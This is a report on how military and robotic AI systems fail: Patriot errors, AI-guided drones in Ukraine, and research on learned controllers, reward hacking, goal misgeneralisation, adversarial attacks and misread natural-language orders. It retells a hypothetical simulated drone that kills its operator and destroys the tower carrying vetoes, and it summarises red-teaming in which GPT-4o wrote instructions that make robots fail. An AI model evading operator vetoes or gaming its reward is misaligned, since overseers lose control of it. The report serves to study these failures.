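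Ding objects that both schools start too late. They look at how armed forces run a system once they have it, although one study of military aviation mishaps attributed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage. His best example is an earlier Patriot failure, in February 1991, when a battery did not intercept a Scud that struck a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and stored one-tenth with a rounding error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system searched the wrong part of the sky.

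Technical specialists knew about the drift and had already written a correction, but they did not rush it because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without a restart. Perrow's theory does not explain this accident well, because the cause was understood and foreseeable. Better habits in the battery might not have helped, since the people who understood the danger worked elsewhere. Ding's remedy is to involve operators early and revise software often, and he cites the software behind the 2021 Kabul airlift as a success. One success is weak evidence for a general method, but his diagnosis fits Dhahran well.

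It also fits much of what happened in 2003. The Tornado was shot down because of known problems, above all an IFF system that had already performed badly in exercises and crews trained to trust the machine. The F/A-18 shootdown is closer to Perrow's kind of accident, because it required a false track, a new standby procedure and a misunderstood mode all at once. Even in that case, someone could have gone through the orders a tactical director might give and checked what each would do with the launchers on standby.

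### The Air Force's target recogniser

There is much less evidence about failures in learned components, and the clearest example comes from a test that put nobody in danger. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program at a public event, the trade outlet Defense One reported. Engineers had trained the program on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it received data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent" of the time, a result Simpson blamed on the training data.

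The 90 per cent was the program's confidence in its own answers, though people often retell this as a fall in accuracy from 90 per cent to 25. Misplaced confidence is in some ways more worrying than a fall in accuracy. An operator who sees a low confidence score can check the answer, but a score of 90 per cent on answers that are mostly wrong gives no such warning. It would also defeat a rule that let the weapon attack only above a certain score.

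Simpson's figures were spoken and approximate. He did not say how many images the testers used, or whether the errors were missed missiles or false alarms, which have very different consequences for a weapon. The example is still valuable because only the view changed; nothing broke and nobody misused the program. A commander could cause the same change without noticing, by ordering a drone to search from a higher altitude.

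### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the most prominent case of a learned component choosing a target. Andrew Kramer reported it for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Later summaries tend not to distinguish between the several layers of evidence.

The physical evidence is solid. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the debris of two AI-guided drones tested by Russia, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer inside was its Jetson Orin. The claim that the computer held navigation images and a target list rests only on the word of Ukrainian officials. Ukraine is a party to the war, and there is no sign that outside specialists have examined the code. Air-defence commanders first suspected autonomy because the drones had no antennas, and they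 say further investigation confirmed it.

The drone's actions in its last seconds, including its probable choice of the propane tanks, are inferred. A target list shows what the software could select, but only a flight log would show what it did select, and none of the accounts mentions one. The cause of the miss is also unknown. The drone hit a wall on its way, so the recogniser may have identified the tanks correctly while the steering failed to clear a building. In that case the fatal error was in navigation, which might have been learned or ordinary code. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, said that developers had trained the drone in virtual reality. Differences between the simulated city and the real one may therefore have caused the miss, although nobody has shown that they did.

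This may not count as unintended behaviour. Local air-defence officials say Russia was deliberately aiming such drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. The drone missed its target, but anyone who launches an explosive at a propane tank in a city can expect a hit to kill people too. The strike is much better evidence that armies now use such weapons than that learned software fails in unexpected ways.

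The Russians could not have called back the half-dozen drones they sent to Zaporizhzhia, even if they had learned a minute after launch that the petrol station was full of families. The Patriot crews, by contrast, could hold their fire after a mistake and even abort their interceptors in flight.

### Other cases from the war in Ukraine

In June 2026, New Scientist made public an earlier use of autonomous drones. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) recounts that in a test two years earlier, a Ukrainian team sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and the drones killed two Russian soldiers. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz's opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) quotes him as saying "We just launch it and we know everything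 will be dead".

By that account nothing went wrong, but under an order to attack everything in an area, no target inside the boundary counts as a mistake, even if the recogniser misidentifies it. Sparing civilians and friendly troops then depends entirely on whoever draws the boundary and on the drones' ability to stay within it. A jammed satellite-navigation signal could be enough to send them outside it.

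Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous systems against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Its former defence minister said the tests killed no civilians, according to Digital Trends. That may well be true, but the claim comes from an official whose ministry ran the tests, and Ukraine does not control the territory where they took place.

In October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own S-70 Okhotniks, a jet-powered combat drone with a wingspan about the length of a fighter, over the Donetsk region. Most analysts assumed that its operators had lost control and that the pilot was trying to keep it out of Ukrainian hands, but the wreckage fell on Ukrainian-held ground. If they are right, this was a basic case of a missing command, and the aircraft could only be stopped by destroying it. No public evidence links the loss to a machine-learning component.

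### The drone that did not kill its operator

The best-known story about a military AI attacking its own side is about an event that never happened. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. In his account, the drone killed its operator for vetoing some attacks. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the vetoes.

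News sites reported this as the result of a real simulation. On 2 June, the Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said that the service had run no such simulation and called the story a "hypothetical thought experiment" (Stephen Losey and Colin Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). Hamilton also said that he had misspoken. The Air Force had an obvious motive to deny the story, but Hamilton's retraction counts for more, and no evidence of a simulation has emerged.

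The correction has spread less widely than the story. A report on ctv.by, the site of a Belarusian broadcaster, describes the simulated test as real and does not mention the denial. It credits The Guardian, via the Russian agency RIA Novosti.

The story is a reasonable thought experiment about scoring rules, because a system that earns points only for destroyed targets could score higher by getting round anyone who withholds permission. Hamilton called the outcome plausible, but he imagined the drone's behaviour, so the story is not evidence of how often a real system would act this way, or whether one has.

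### How secrecy and selective reporting distort the record

How much the public learns about a mishap depends largely on who was harmed. The Tornado belonged to an ally, so the RAF's investigators had witness statements from both countries, the flight recorder and the wreckage. The Ministry of Defence then published a summary that identified the faults on both sides. But the Defense Science Board released only a summary of its findings on the Patriot, and the full report is classified. When the victims are on the enemy's side, outsiders usually have to rely on debris or on someone deciding to talk. The Bakhmut test stayed out of the press for two years, until a manufacturer described it.

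Companies and armed forces have good reason to publicise successes and keep failures quiet. Reporters and campaigners look for failures, and dramatic ones get far more attention than uneventful flights. The resulting record has many striking stories but almost no data on how often the systems were used. Anyone can calculate the Patriot's rate of mistaken shootdowns per engagement in 2003, but no comparable figures exist for the AI-guided drones in Ukraine.

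Databases that collect incidents from press reports repeat errors in those reports and add others. The AI Incident Database lists an article from The Register, *Patriot missile* (2004), under two entries. One names the US Air Force as the Patriot's operator, although the Army ran it. The other says that the F/A-18 pilot died "upon approval to fire", when the order was to get ready. Both also classify a failure of a system without learned components as an AI incident, the same problem as with the drone boats. A machine-written summary in OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) says that the drone in Zaporizhzhia "struck a gas station". According to the original reporting, it hit a wall before it got there, which matters for determining which part of the software failed.

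The scarcity of documented failures by learned components is weak evidence that they are rare. After a Patriot battery fires by mistake, its crew and data are still available to investigators, whereas a one-way attack drone usually destroys its own computer when it works. If the drone flies without a radio link, Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out, it can be impossible to verify afterwards what it detected or targeted. The makers of the Zaporizhzhia drones are also unlikely to leave another module unencrypted, so investigators may find it harder to recover data from later ones.

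## Why do learned components fail on commands they were not trained for?

Public accounts of military mishaps contain little about learned components, so the best evidence on how these components handle unusual commands comes from simulations and civilian robots, mostly walking robots. A walking robot is a reasonable stand-in for a drone boat because both must follow speed and direction commands without tipping over.

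A controller is the software that turns such a command into movement. It is a function, *a* = π(*o*, *c*), where *o* is the sensor observation, *c* is the command and *a* is the action. In *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (2026), the command consists of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a rate of turn. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a simple controller for a four-legged robot. The controller takes in 48 numbers, of which only three are the command and the other 45 describe the robot's tilt, motion and joints. It returns a target position for each of 12 joints.

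In a learned controller, nobody writes the rule that connects these numbers. Engineers choose a set of commands for practice, and a training program adjusts the controller until it scores well on average:

average score = Σ *p*(*c*) × *R*(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the share of training that uses command *c*, and *R*(*c*) is the controller's average reward for that command. If a command never comes up in training, *p*(*c*) is zero and *R*(*c*) drops out of the sum, so the controller would get the same score whether it obeyed that command perfectly or capsized the boat. Controllers often do reasonably well just outside their training set, because similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

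An average failure rate can also hide consistent failures on particular commands within the trained range. In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026), a simulated humanoid fell in 21 of 1,024 runs, or 2.1 per cent, on commands from its trained range. That rate could come from random falls across all commands, or from the robot falling every time on about a fiftieth of them and never on the rest.

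The timing of a command can also be unfamiliar to a controller. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) describes a typical setup in which the training program draws each of the three command values at random between −1 and 1, then holds the command fixed for the whole run. A controller trained this way gets no practice at switching commands mid-stride. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) offers a way to measure the effect of timing, by making the same change either before a robot starts or partway through. When the testers replayed 478 runs without changing anything, only one had a different outcome, so the comparison should detect fairly small effects.

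### Two extremes at once

Suppose engineers train a boat's controller on speeds from 0 to 10 metres a second and turn rates from 0 to 0.5 radians a second (about 29 degrees). They include the sharpest turns only at speeds up to 4 metres a second, and only gentle turns above that. This could easily happen unintentionally, for example if the data came from human helmsmen, who would have slowed down before turning hard.

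| Command | Speed (m/s) | Turn rate (rad/s) | Speed × turn rate (m/s²) | Passes a check of each value? | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, gentle turn | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Slow, sharp turn | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Fast, sharp turn | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | Yes | No |

An interlock that checks whether the speed is at most 10 and the turn rate at most 0.5 will accept all three commands. But the sideways acceleration, which is speed multiplied by turn rate, is two and a half times the highest value in training in the last row. The controller was not trained on how the boat leans or slides under that load.

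Programmers could add a rule that the product must not exceed 2. That works here because the physics is simple and somebody thought of it. A real command may also include a depth, a formation, a payload setting and a time limit, and it isn't obvious which combinations matter.

When a command has only two values, testers can try every combination on a grid. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) divided a walking robot's speed and turn commands into 41 steps each and ran each of the 1,681 pairs five times. With six values, the same grid would have 41⁶, or about 4.75 billion, combinations, so testers need more efficient search methods.

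*Learning to Walk With Less* draws each value independently in training, which produces combinations of extreme values, but only rarely. Two values both land in the top tenth of their ranges once in 100 draws, and six values all do so once in a million.

Learned components can sometimes handle new combinations of conditions. In *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026), robots trained on some combinations of horizontal and vertical shadow direction coped with the combinations left out of training. The same approach failed for the position and direction of a light source. A plausible reason is that what the camera picks up depends on both light settings together, so learning about each one separately isn't enough. A boat's speed and turn rate seem more like the light settings, because their effects multiply.

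*Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) reports a more encouraging case, in which a controller passed through a gate 94 per cent of the time on combinations held back from training. But a mathematical measure of its stability, which was fairly steady on trained combinations, occasionally jumped into the hundreds on the new ones, depending on the random numbers used in training. The controller behaved better than the measure suggested. This is still a problem for a developer who hopes to certify the controller in advance, because the measure is least informative on untested commands.

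### Commands beyond the trained range

The simplest kind of command outside the training set is one larger than any in it. In *PACE*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a four-legged robot on speeds between −1 and 1 metre a second, then commanded 2 metres a second in simulation. Training had also varied the robot's weight, motor strength and ground friction at random, which is known as domain randomisation. Even so, the standard controller fell repeatedly at first, and its speed was off by an average of 0.565 metres a second over the 12-second test. Here the distribution shift was in the command, whereas the Air Force's target recogniser failed because of a shift in the pictures.

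Han and colleagues also built a better controller. It compares the robot's motion with a simple physics model, estimates the unexplained force on each joint and applies an opposite force. It also passes the estimate to the learned part. Under the same command, the improved robot's median error was 0.11 metres a second, and 95 per cent of its errors were below 0.25. So a controller can work well beyond its trained range, at least for one command in one simulator. The physical robot later carried 11.5 kilograms after training with at most 3, but the published test at 2 metres a second was only simulated. A simple range check would have caught the 2 metres a second command, but not the boat's fast, sharp turn.

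Engineers usually widen training with domain randomisation, and its value depends heavily on what they vary. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) gave a physical humanoid an easy command, to walk at 0.4 metres a second, and changed only the conditions, by adding extra batteries and using soft ground. The controllers trained with ordinary domain randomisation all collapsed, while those trained with direct disturbances to the forces at the joints walked steadily in every case.

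Engineers can also be wrong about the range they trained on. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid in stages, raising its speed limit as it improved. One stage reached 1.7 metres a second, but the next went back to 1.0 and stayed there for 2,000 rounds of training because the saved file contained the controller but not the speed limit. Anyone reading the earlier stage's records would have overestimated how much recent practice the robot had at high speed.

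### Equally good controllers that behave differently

Two controllers that do the same thing on every trained command get the same training score, even if they behave differently on other commands. In the boat example, speed times turn rate never exceeds 2 in training. If we add *k* × max(0, speed × turn rate − 2) degrees to the rudder angle of a controller that steers well, the added term is zero throughout training, whatever *k* is. At top speed and the sharpest turn it equals 3*k*, so a *k* of 5 adds 15 degrees of rudder and a *k* of −5 subtracts 15. Which of these controllers the engineers end up with may depend on chance.

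D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed this in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of one model on the same pictures by the same method, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The copies performed almost identically on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. Average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Scores on the standard test were a poor guide to which copies would do best on the altered pictures, so picking the top scorer wouldn't have helped.

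A larger model, pretrained on far more images, did much better on average, but its copies also varied more on low-contrast pictures than on the standard test. They averaged 86.2 per cent on the standard test, again with a spread of about 0.1 points, and 46.2 per cent on low-contrast pictures, with a spread of 1.9 points.

These results are six years old and come from classifiers, but more recent work finds something similar in robots. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained robot hand controllers with different random seeds, and they learned different ways of doing the task. Some turned a peg round by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, which worked in simulation but was unreliable on a real robot. The developers therefore tested each controller with random errors added to its movements and kept the one that performed best.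 Scores on this test matched real performance well, so a suitable stress test can separate controllers that ordinary scores can't.

Pretraining doesn't reliably remove differences between seeds either. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared several learned controllers for a cheap robot arm. With SmolVLA, a pretrained model, the seeds differed in whether the arm started moving at all. With a smaller model trained from scratch, the seeds differed no more than chance would explain. In a repeat test of identical software, 40 of 120 trials had a different outcome, so with only a handful of trials per version, a seed may look bad by chance.

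### Rewards that pay for the wrong behaviour

A controller can also fail because its reward doesn't match what the engineers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such cases, known as reward hacking, into those caused by a flawed scoring rule and those caused by a loophole in the training environment, such as a simulator bug.

Bora's humanoid crept forward on every command to stop because its reward rule was flawed. When told to stand still, the robot earned exp(−*v*²/0.25) points, where *v* was the speed at which it drifted. Standing perfectly still earned 1 point, drifting at 0.2 metres a second earned exp(−0.16), or about 0.85, and drifting at 0.05 earned 0.99. The penalty for a small drift was so slight that any small advantage of moving outweighed it, and stepping forward a little can be easier than balancing on the spot.

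The remedy was a penalty of 1.5 points for each metre per second of speed, applied only when the command was zero. This deducted a further 0.3 points for a drift of 0.2 metres per second, and the measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

"Stop" was in the training set, but this failure is still relevant because operators fall back on that command when something unusual happens. If a boat's controller accepts 0.2 metres a second as a stop, the boat would move 12 metres in a minute and could hit a nearby pier.

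A robot can fail in this way and still score well. When Bora removed a penalty on twisting the waist, the robot held its waist at the 45-degree limit for the entire run. Yet it earned a higher reward than the corrected version (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8 per cent against 5.3). All of this evidence comes from one researcher and one simulated robot, so it can't show how common such errors are.

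Most rewards also combine several aims, and obeying the command is only one of them. In *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026), a small humanoid near a ledge sometimes ignored its commanded speed in order to stay stable, because falling would have ended the run. Most people would want a walking robot to do this, but it is less clearly desirable in a boat ordered to clear a channel immediately. In either case, the operator needs to know about it beforehand.

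### The right reward but the wrong goal

A component trained with a correct reward may still learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the character generally ignored it and ran competently to the end.

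The program had learned to go right, which in training always took it to the coin. To check this, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 cases where the character reached the wall, it kept going through it. In a maze game, they trained another program to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, apparently because it had learned the colour instead of the shape.

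A boat could make the same mistake if, say, every destination in its trials had a marker buoy. If it were then ordered to an unmarked position near a buoy, it might steer to the buoy instead, while still avoiding other vessels. Safeguards that check for collisions or a dangerous lean would not detect the error.

More varied training helps. When only 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins, the program went for the coin far more often. But designers have to know which variations to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out when ordinary training can leave a program with the wrong goal. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a fraction α of the training cases distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one. A program with the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. If training stops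 within ε of the best possible score, and α is no bigger than ε, the wrong goal can survive. For example, if one case in 1,000 distinguishes the goals and training stops 1 per cent short of the best possible score, the score gives no reason to expect the right goal.

Their alternative is to keep choosing the training cases with the highest regret, meaning the gap between the program's score and the best achievable one. A program with the wrong goal scores badly in the cases that expose the error, so training uses those cases more often. In theory, this keeps the program within a margin ε of the best score under any mix of the cases considered. In simple grid worlds, current versions of the method did better than varying the cases at random, but still sometimes produced programs with the wrong goal.

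The theory assumes that engineers can simulate the cases that would reveal a failure and score them correctly. That seems realistic for a moved coin, but it is much harder for a decoy that nobody on the engineers' side has encountered.

### Sequences that make a walking robot fall

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the unusual condition themselves. Shi and colleagues instead trained a second program to find a walking robot's weaknesses, rewarding it when the robot fell. They first tested the simple 48-number controller in simulation, where the program pushed the robot's body as it walked forward. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The trained program, using pushes of the same strength, made the robot fall every time.

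The next test used a much more robust controller, which had been part of the winning team's equipment in an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The attacker could change the speed command by up to 0.5 metres a second, add an error of up to 3 degrees to the robot's sense of its own tilt, and push the robot's feet with up to 15 newtons. It had to make each of these changes gradually.

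None of the three worked alone, but any two together made the robot fall. The team confirmed the combination of commands and tilt errors on the real robot, stopping the test just before the robot hit the ground. The attack failed when the tilt error was capped at 2 degrees. A 3-degree error is plausible, since the robot's estimate of its tilt was off by nearly that much during an ordinary walk indoors.

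For a well-trained robot, then, commands within a modest range were dangerous only when another input was slightly wrong at the same moment. A weaker controller may have less margin for error. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), random disturbances to the speed command alone cut a two-legged robot's success rate to 12 per cent at the highest level of disturbance. A version trained against an adversary succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

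Shi and colleagues used the same remedy with good results, retraining the contest-winning controller with a 5 per cent chance of meeting the attacker. A newly trained attacker could then no longer make the robot fall, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, and the robot followed normal commands about as accurately as before. But retraining may only fix the weakness that the attacker found. In a separate experiment, a robot whose controller had been hardened against pushes to one side still fell when the next attacker pushed it to the other side.

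People are much worse than the attacking program at finding these sequences. The team gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to knock over the simple robot in simulation, using joysticks to push it and alter its commands. Only three succeeded, and the quickest needed four seconds on average, compared with 1.4 for the program. An engineer who tests a controller for an afternoon and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned rather little about its worst case.

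Conventional controllers can have this problem too. The same method also made a simulated robot fall when its controller calculated its steps from an explicit physics model. Replacing a learned component with conventional software makes its rules easier to inspect, but a bad combination of inputs can still make the machine fail.

### What carries over to weapons

None of these experiments used a weapon or a military boat. The coin and maze results come from video games, and most of the command-following results come from simulation. The percentages are therefore almost useless for estimating how often a particular drone would fail. A legged robot can lose its balance in a fraction of a second, while a boat at low speed may give a person or a runtime monitor time to react.

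These mechanisms should carry over to military systems, because they depend on how training works and not on what the machine is for. A military robot's training score can give no weight to a command, just as a civilian robot's can. The findings about image recognition probably transfer most directly, since weapons with learned recognisers use broadly similar software. For example, Simpson's experimental program for the Air Force showed the same weakness when it did badly after the viewing angle changed.

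The attack results need more caution because the attacking program received the robot's internal measurements at every step and could practise against the controller without limit. An enemy at sea would normally have neither advantage, but could capture a drone and rehearse against a copy of its software. Jamming or false navigation signals could also supply the second faulty input that Shi and colleagues needed.

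Military developers also retrain their software, often quickly, as the enemy adapts. The work on random seeds suggests that each retraining can produce a different controller even when the data and training procedure stay the same. A boat that handled an unusual command safely last month may mishandle it after an update, even if its scores on the standard test are unchanged.

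## What can go wrong when orders are given in ordinary language?

The walking robots took their commands as a few numbers, so testers could at least define a range and try values outside it. Orders in ordinary language have no such range, because people can word the same order in thousands of ways and some wordings are ambiguous. Developers are nevertheless using language models to translate commanders' orders for machines, mainly because talking is quicker than programming a route.

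### How a sentence becomes a task

Suppose a commander tells a group of armed drones to "hold the area north of the bridge until the convoy clears". In a cautious design, speech-recognition software turns the order into text. A language model then fills in a form, or structured task, with fields for the action, the area, the end condition and permission to use force. Ordinary code checks the form, and the drones' own software carries out the task.

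Speech recognition can get a single word wrong. Over engine noise, it might transcribe "bridge" as "ridge", and because the sentence would still make sense, later stages of the system might not flag the error.

The language model then has to supply details that the commander left out.

| Part of the order | One reading | Another reading | What the wrong one could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hold" | Circle and watch | Keep everyone out, by force if necessary | Drones attack people the commander only wanted watched. |
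| "the area north of" | The first 500 metres of road | Everything up to the next town | Drones stray over a neighbouring unit. |
| "the bridge" | The road bridge | The railway bridge two kilometres away | The convoy crosses without cover. |
| "until the convoy clears" | Until the last lorry is off the bridge | Until the last lorry has left the area | Drones leave while lorries are still on the exposed road. |

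If an order has four parts and each can be read in two ways, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks, and the commander meant one of them. A model that picks the intended reading of each part 95 per cent of the time, independently, gets the whole order right 0.95⁴ ≈ 81 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent is invented, but small chances of error add up in this way in any order with several parts.

The order also doesn't cover what to do if the convoy turns back. A human subordinate would probably call in and ask, whereas drones with no instruction for this case might circle until their batteries ran low.

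Ordinary code can reject a form that has no end condition or specifies an area outside the mission boundary. But it can't determine which bridge the commander meant, so all 16 tasks might pass the check. Even a correct task can fail if it puts a learned controller in conditions it wasn't trained for.

Some designs, such as vision-language-action models, turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, with no intermediate form that a person or a program could check before the machine moves. Most public experiments on wording concern these models.

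### The Pentagon's contest for voice-controlled swarms

The most prominent military attempt at language control is a Pentagon prize contest worth up to $100 million. The Defense Innovation Unit (2026) launched it on 13 January with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which has taken over part of the Replicator programme. Competitors are building an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into instructions for many kinds of uncrewed vehicle.

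The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a six-month contest in five phases, the later of which include finding and engaging targets. The contest has apparently overrun, since the Pentagon promised results when it is complete in a statement of 19 November, reported in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

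Evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload and worked with a range of vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Neither criterion measures how often the software misreads an order. The workload criterion could even favour software that never questions an ambiguous order, because answering questions adds to the operator's work.

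Entrants in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest give language models different roles. OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's speech into digital instructions, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Several defence officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translation, The Decoder reports. SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, were reportedly working together on the whole project. Anthropic also submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Google withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

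Limiting the model to translating orders is sensible, but it offers less protection than it seems to, because the translation determines where the drones go and may determine what they are allowed to attack. Even without targeting authority, the model could enter the wrong bridge in the drones' instructions.

Fury, software from the defence start-up Scout AI (not the Anduril jet of the same name), turns a commander's order into a plan and submits it for approval. It then gives each vehicle its task in natural language. Going by the company's description, the commander approves the plan but not these individual instructions, which could also be misread.

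*An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots* reports that the company's demonstration order was "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield and send confirmation". According to TechSpot, the system carried out the strike on an unarmed truck without real-time human intervention. An airfield can be kilometres long, so "500 meters east" depends on whether the software measures from the perimeter or from the middle of the runway. The difference hardly matters with one truck on a test range, but it could matter on a road with several blue trucks.

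### Did the F-22 pilot use ordinary language?

An F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight in October 2026, probably without using ordinary language. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, relays the Air Force's account that the pilot acted as a "quarterback" and that the jet's software "interpreted and executed" high-level directives, which could have been button presses as easily as spoken sentences. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* says the pilot sent the directives to a single jet, which flew manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, but it doesn't say how the pilot entered them. A Vietnamese news report, Soha's *Phi công F-22 lần đầu điều khiển UAV chiến đấu YFQ-44A Fury*, mentions a secure data link, which can carry either kind of order.

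The best clue is an earlier test in which, according to Lockheed Martin (2025), an F-22 pilot used a cockpit interface to make another drone fly "a specific mission profile". That sounds like a choice from prepared options. If the October flight worked the same way, engineers had already fixed what each directive meant, and the software only had to work out how to fly it.

### The same order in different words

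The experiments on wording mostly use simulated robot arms that move household objects. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for wordings that make a robot fail. The AI model GPT-4o was given an image of the robot's surroundings and a bare task label such as "open drawer", and it wrote instructions that a user might plausibly give. A simulator ran the robot on each instruction. Those that made the robot fail went back to GPT-4o as examples for the next round.

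A robot model called 3D-Diffuser succeeded 90 per cent of the time on the original instructions for CALVIN, a set of 27 tabletop tasks, but only 53 per cent on the new ones. On another set, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79 per cent to 3 per cent. It never opened the drawer when told to "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself". The researchers suspect that the robot had learned very little about how people talk from RLBench's original instructions, which came from templates.

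OpenVLA, a model with about 35 times as many parameters, also did badly. It picked up a Coke can in 76 per cent of runs with the standard instruction and 31 per cent with the generated ones. It succeeded with "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" but failed with "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can". The researchers found no clear pattern in its failures, so a user couldn't easily learn which phrases to avoid.

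Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the test. The list of worst instructions pairs "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" with a task labelled "push into drawer", so a robot that followed the instruction would presumably have scored zero. The search also favoured wordings that caused failures, so the 53 per cent figure does not estimate how the robot would do with ordinary users. When GPT-4o simply rephrased the original CALVIN instructions, success fell to 67 per cent, which is probably a fairer figure.

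Newer models still fail more often when instructions are reworded. *CoBoVLA* (2026) compares results on LIBERO-Para, a collection of paraphrased instructions, where models that succeed 97 to 99 per cent of the time on the standard wording fall to between 46 and 76 per cent. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) changed one word or phrase at a time. The robot model π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in every run when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2 per cent of runs when told to "switch on the hot plate". Chance doesn't explain a gap of 98 points over 50 runs per wording, although the paper's statistics don't correct for testing 426 pairs of wordings, about 21 of which would look significant by chance alone.

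A model can process the language of an order correctly and still carry the order out wrongly. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers ran a standard instruction and its paraphrase in identical conditions and replaced a single internal feature, which raised the success rate from 60 to 96 per cent. They concluded that the language part of the model had preserved the correct task and that the part producing the movements had mishandled it.

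A system that copes with unfamiliar images may still fail on unfamiliar wording. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ranks a model called Cosmos Policy second for general robustness but fifth on paraphrased instructions. A drone that has passed trials in fog and snow would still need separate trials with orders phrased in different ways.

### Missing, contradictory and unsafe orders

A robot can do well on paraphrased instructions because it ignores the instructions altogether. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrasing changed the success rate of a model called ACT by less than 1 per cent, and the researchers suspect that the instruction had no influence on what it did. Watts and Cui cite an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, in which nonsense instructions did not reduce success rates because the robots repeated a memorised movement. Like the CoinRun program that ran to the end of the level wherever the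 coin was, these robots looked obedient only because the test tasks matched what they already did. A drone with this flaw would pass a paraphrase test but fly the same mission regardless of its orders.

π0.5 did respond to its instructions, but imperfectly. With two simulated arms, its success rate fell by 64 per cent, relative to normal, when *Colosseum V2* paraphrased the instruction. It fell by 72 per cent with no instruction, 88 per cent with the instruction for a different task, and 91 per cent with random English words. So with no order at all, the robot still completed the original task more than a quarter as often as usual. In a weapon, those remaining "successes" would be the alarming cases. The success rate also doesn't show what the robot did the rest of the time, and standing still is very different from knocking something over.

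Karnik and colleagues also had GPT-4o write instructions that would make objects fall off the table, and the robot carried some of them out. Innocent instructions sometimes had the same result. One was "Adjust the position of the arm's base without moving the arm itself", which is nearly contradictory because an arm normally moves with its base. The safe response would have been to stop, but the robot moved and objects fell. The researchers give only examples of unsafe behaviour, so it isn't clear how common it was.

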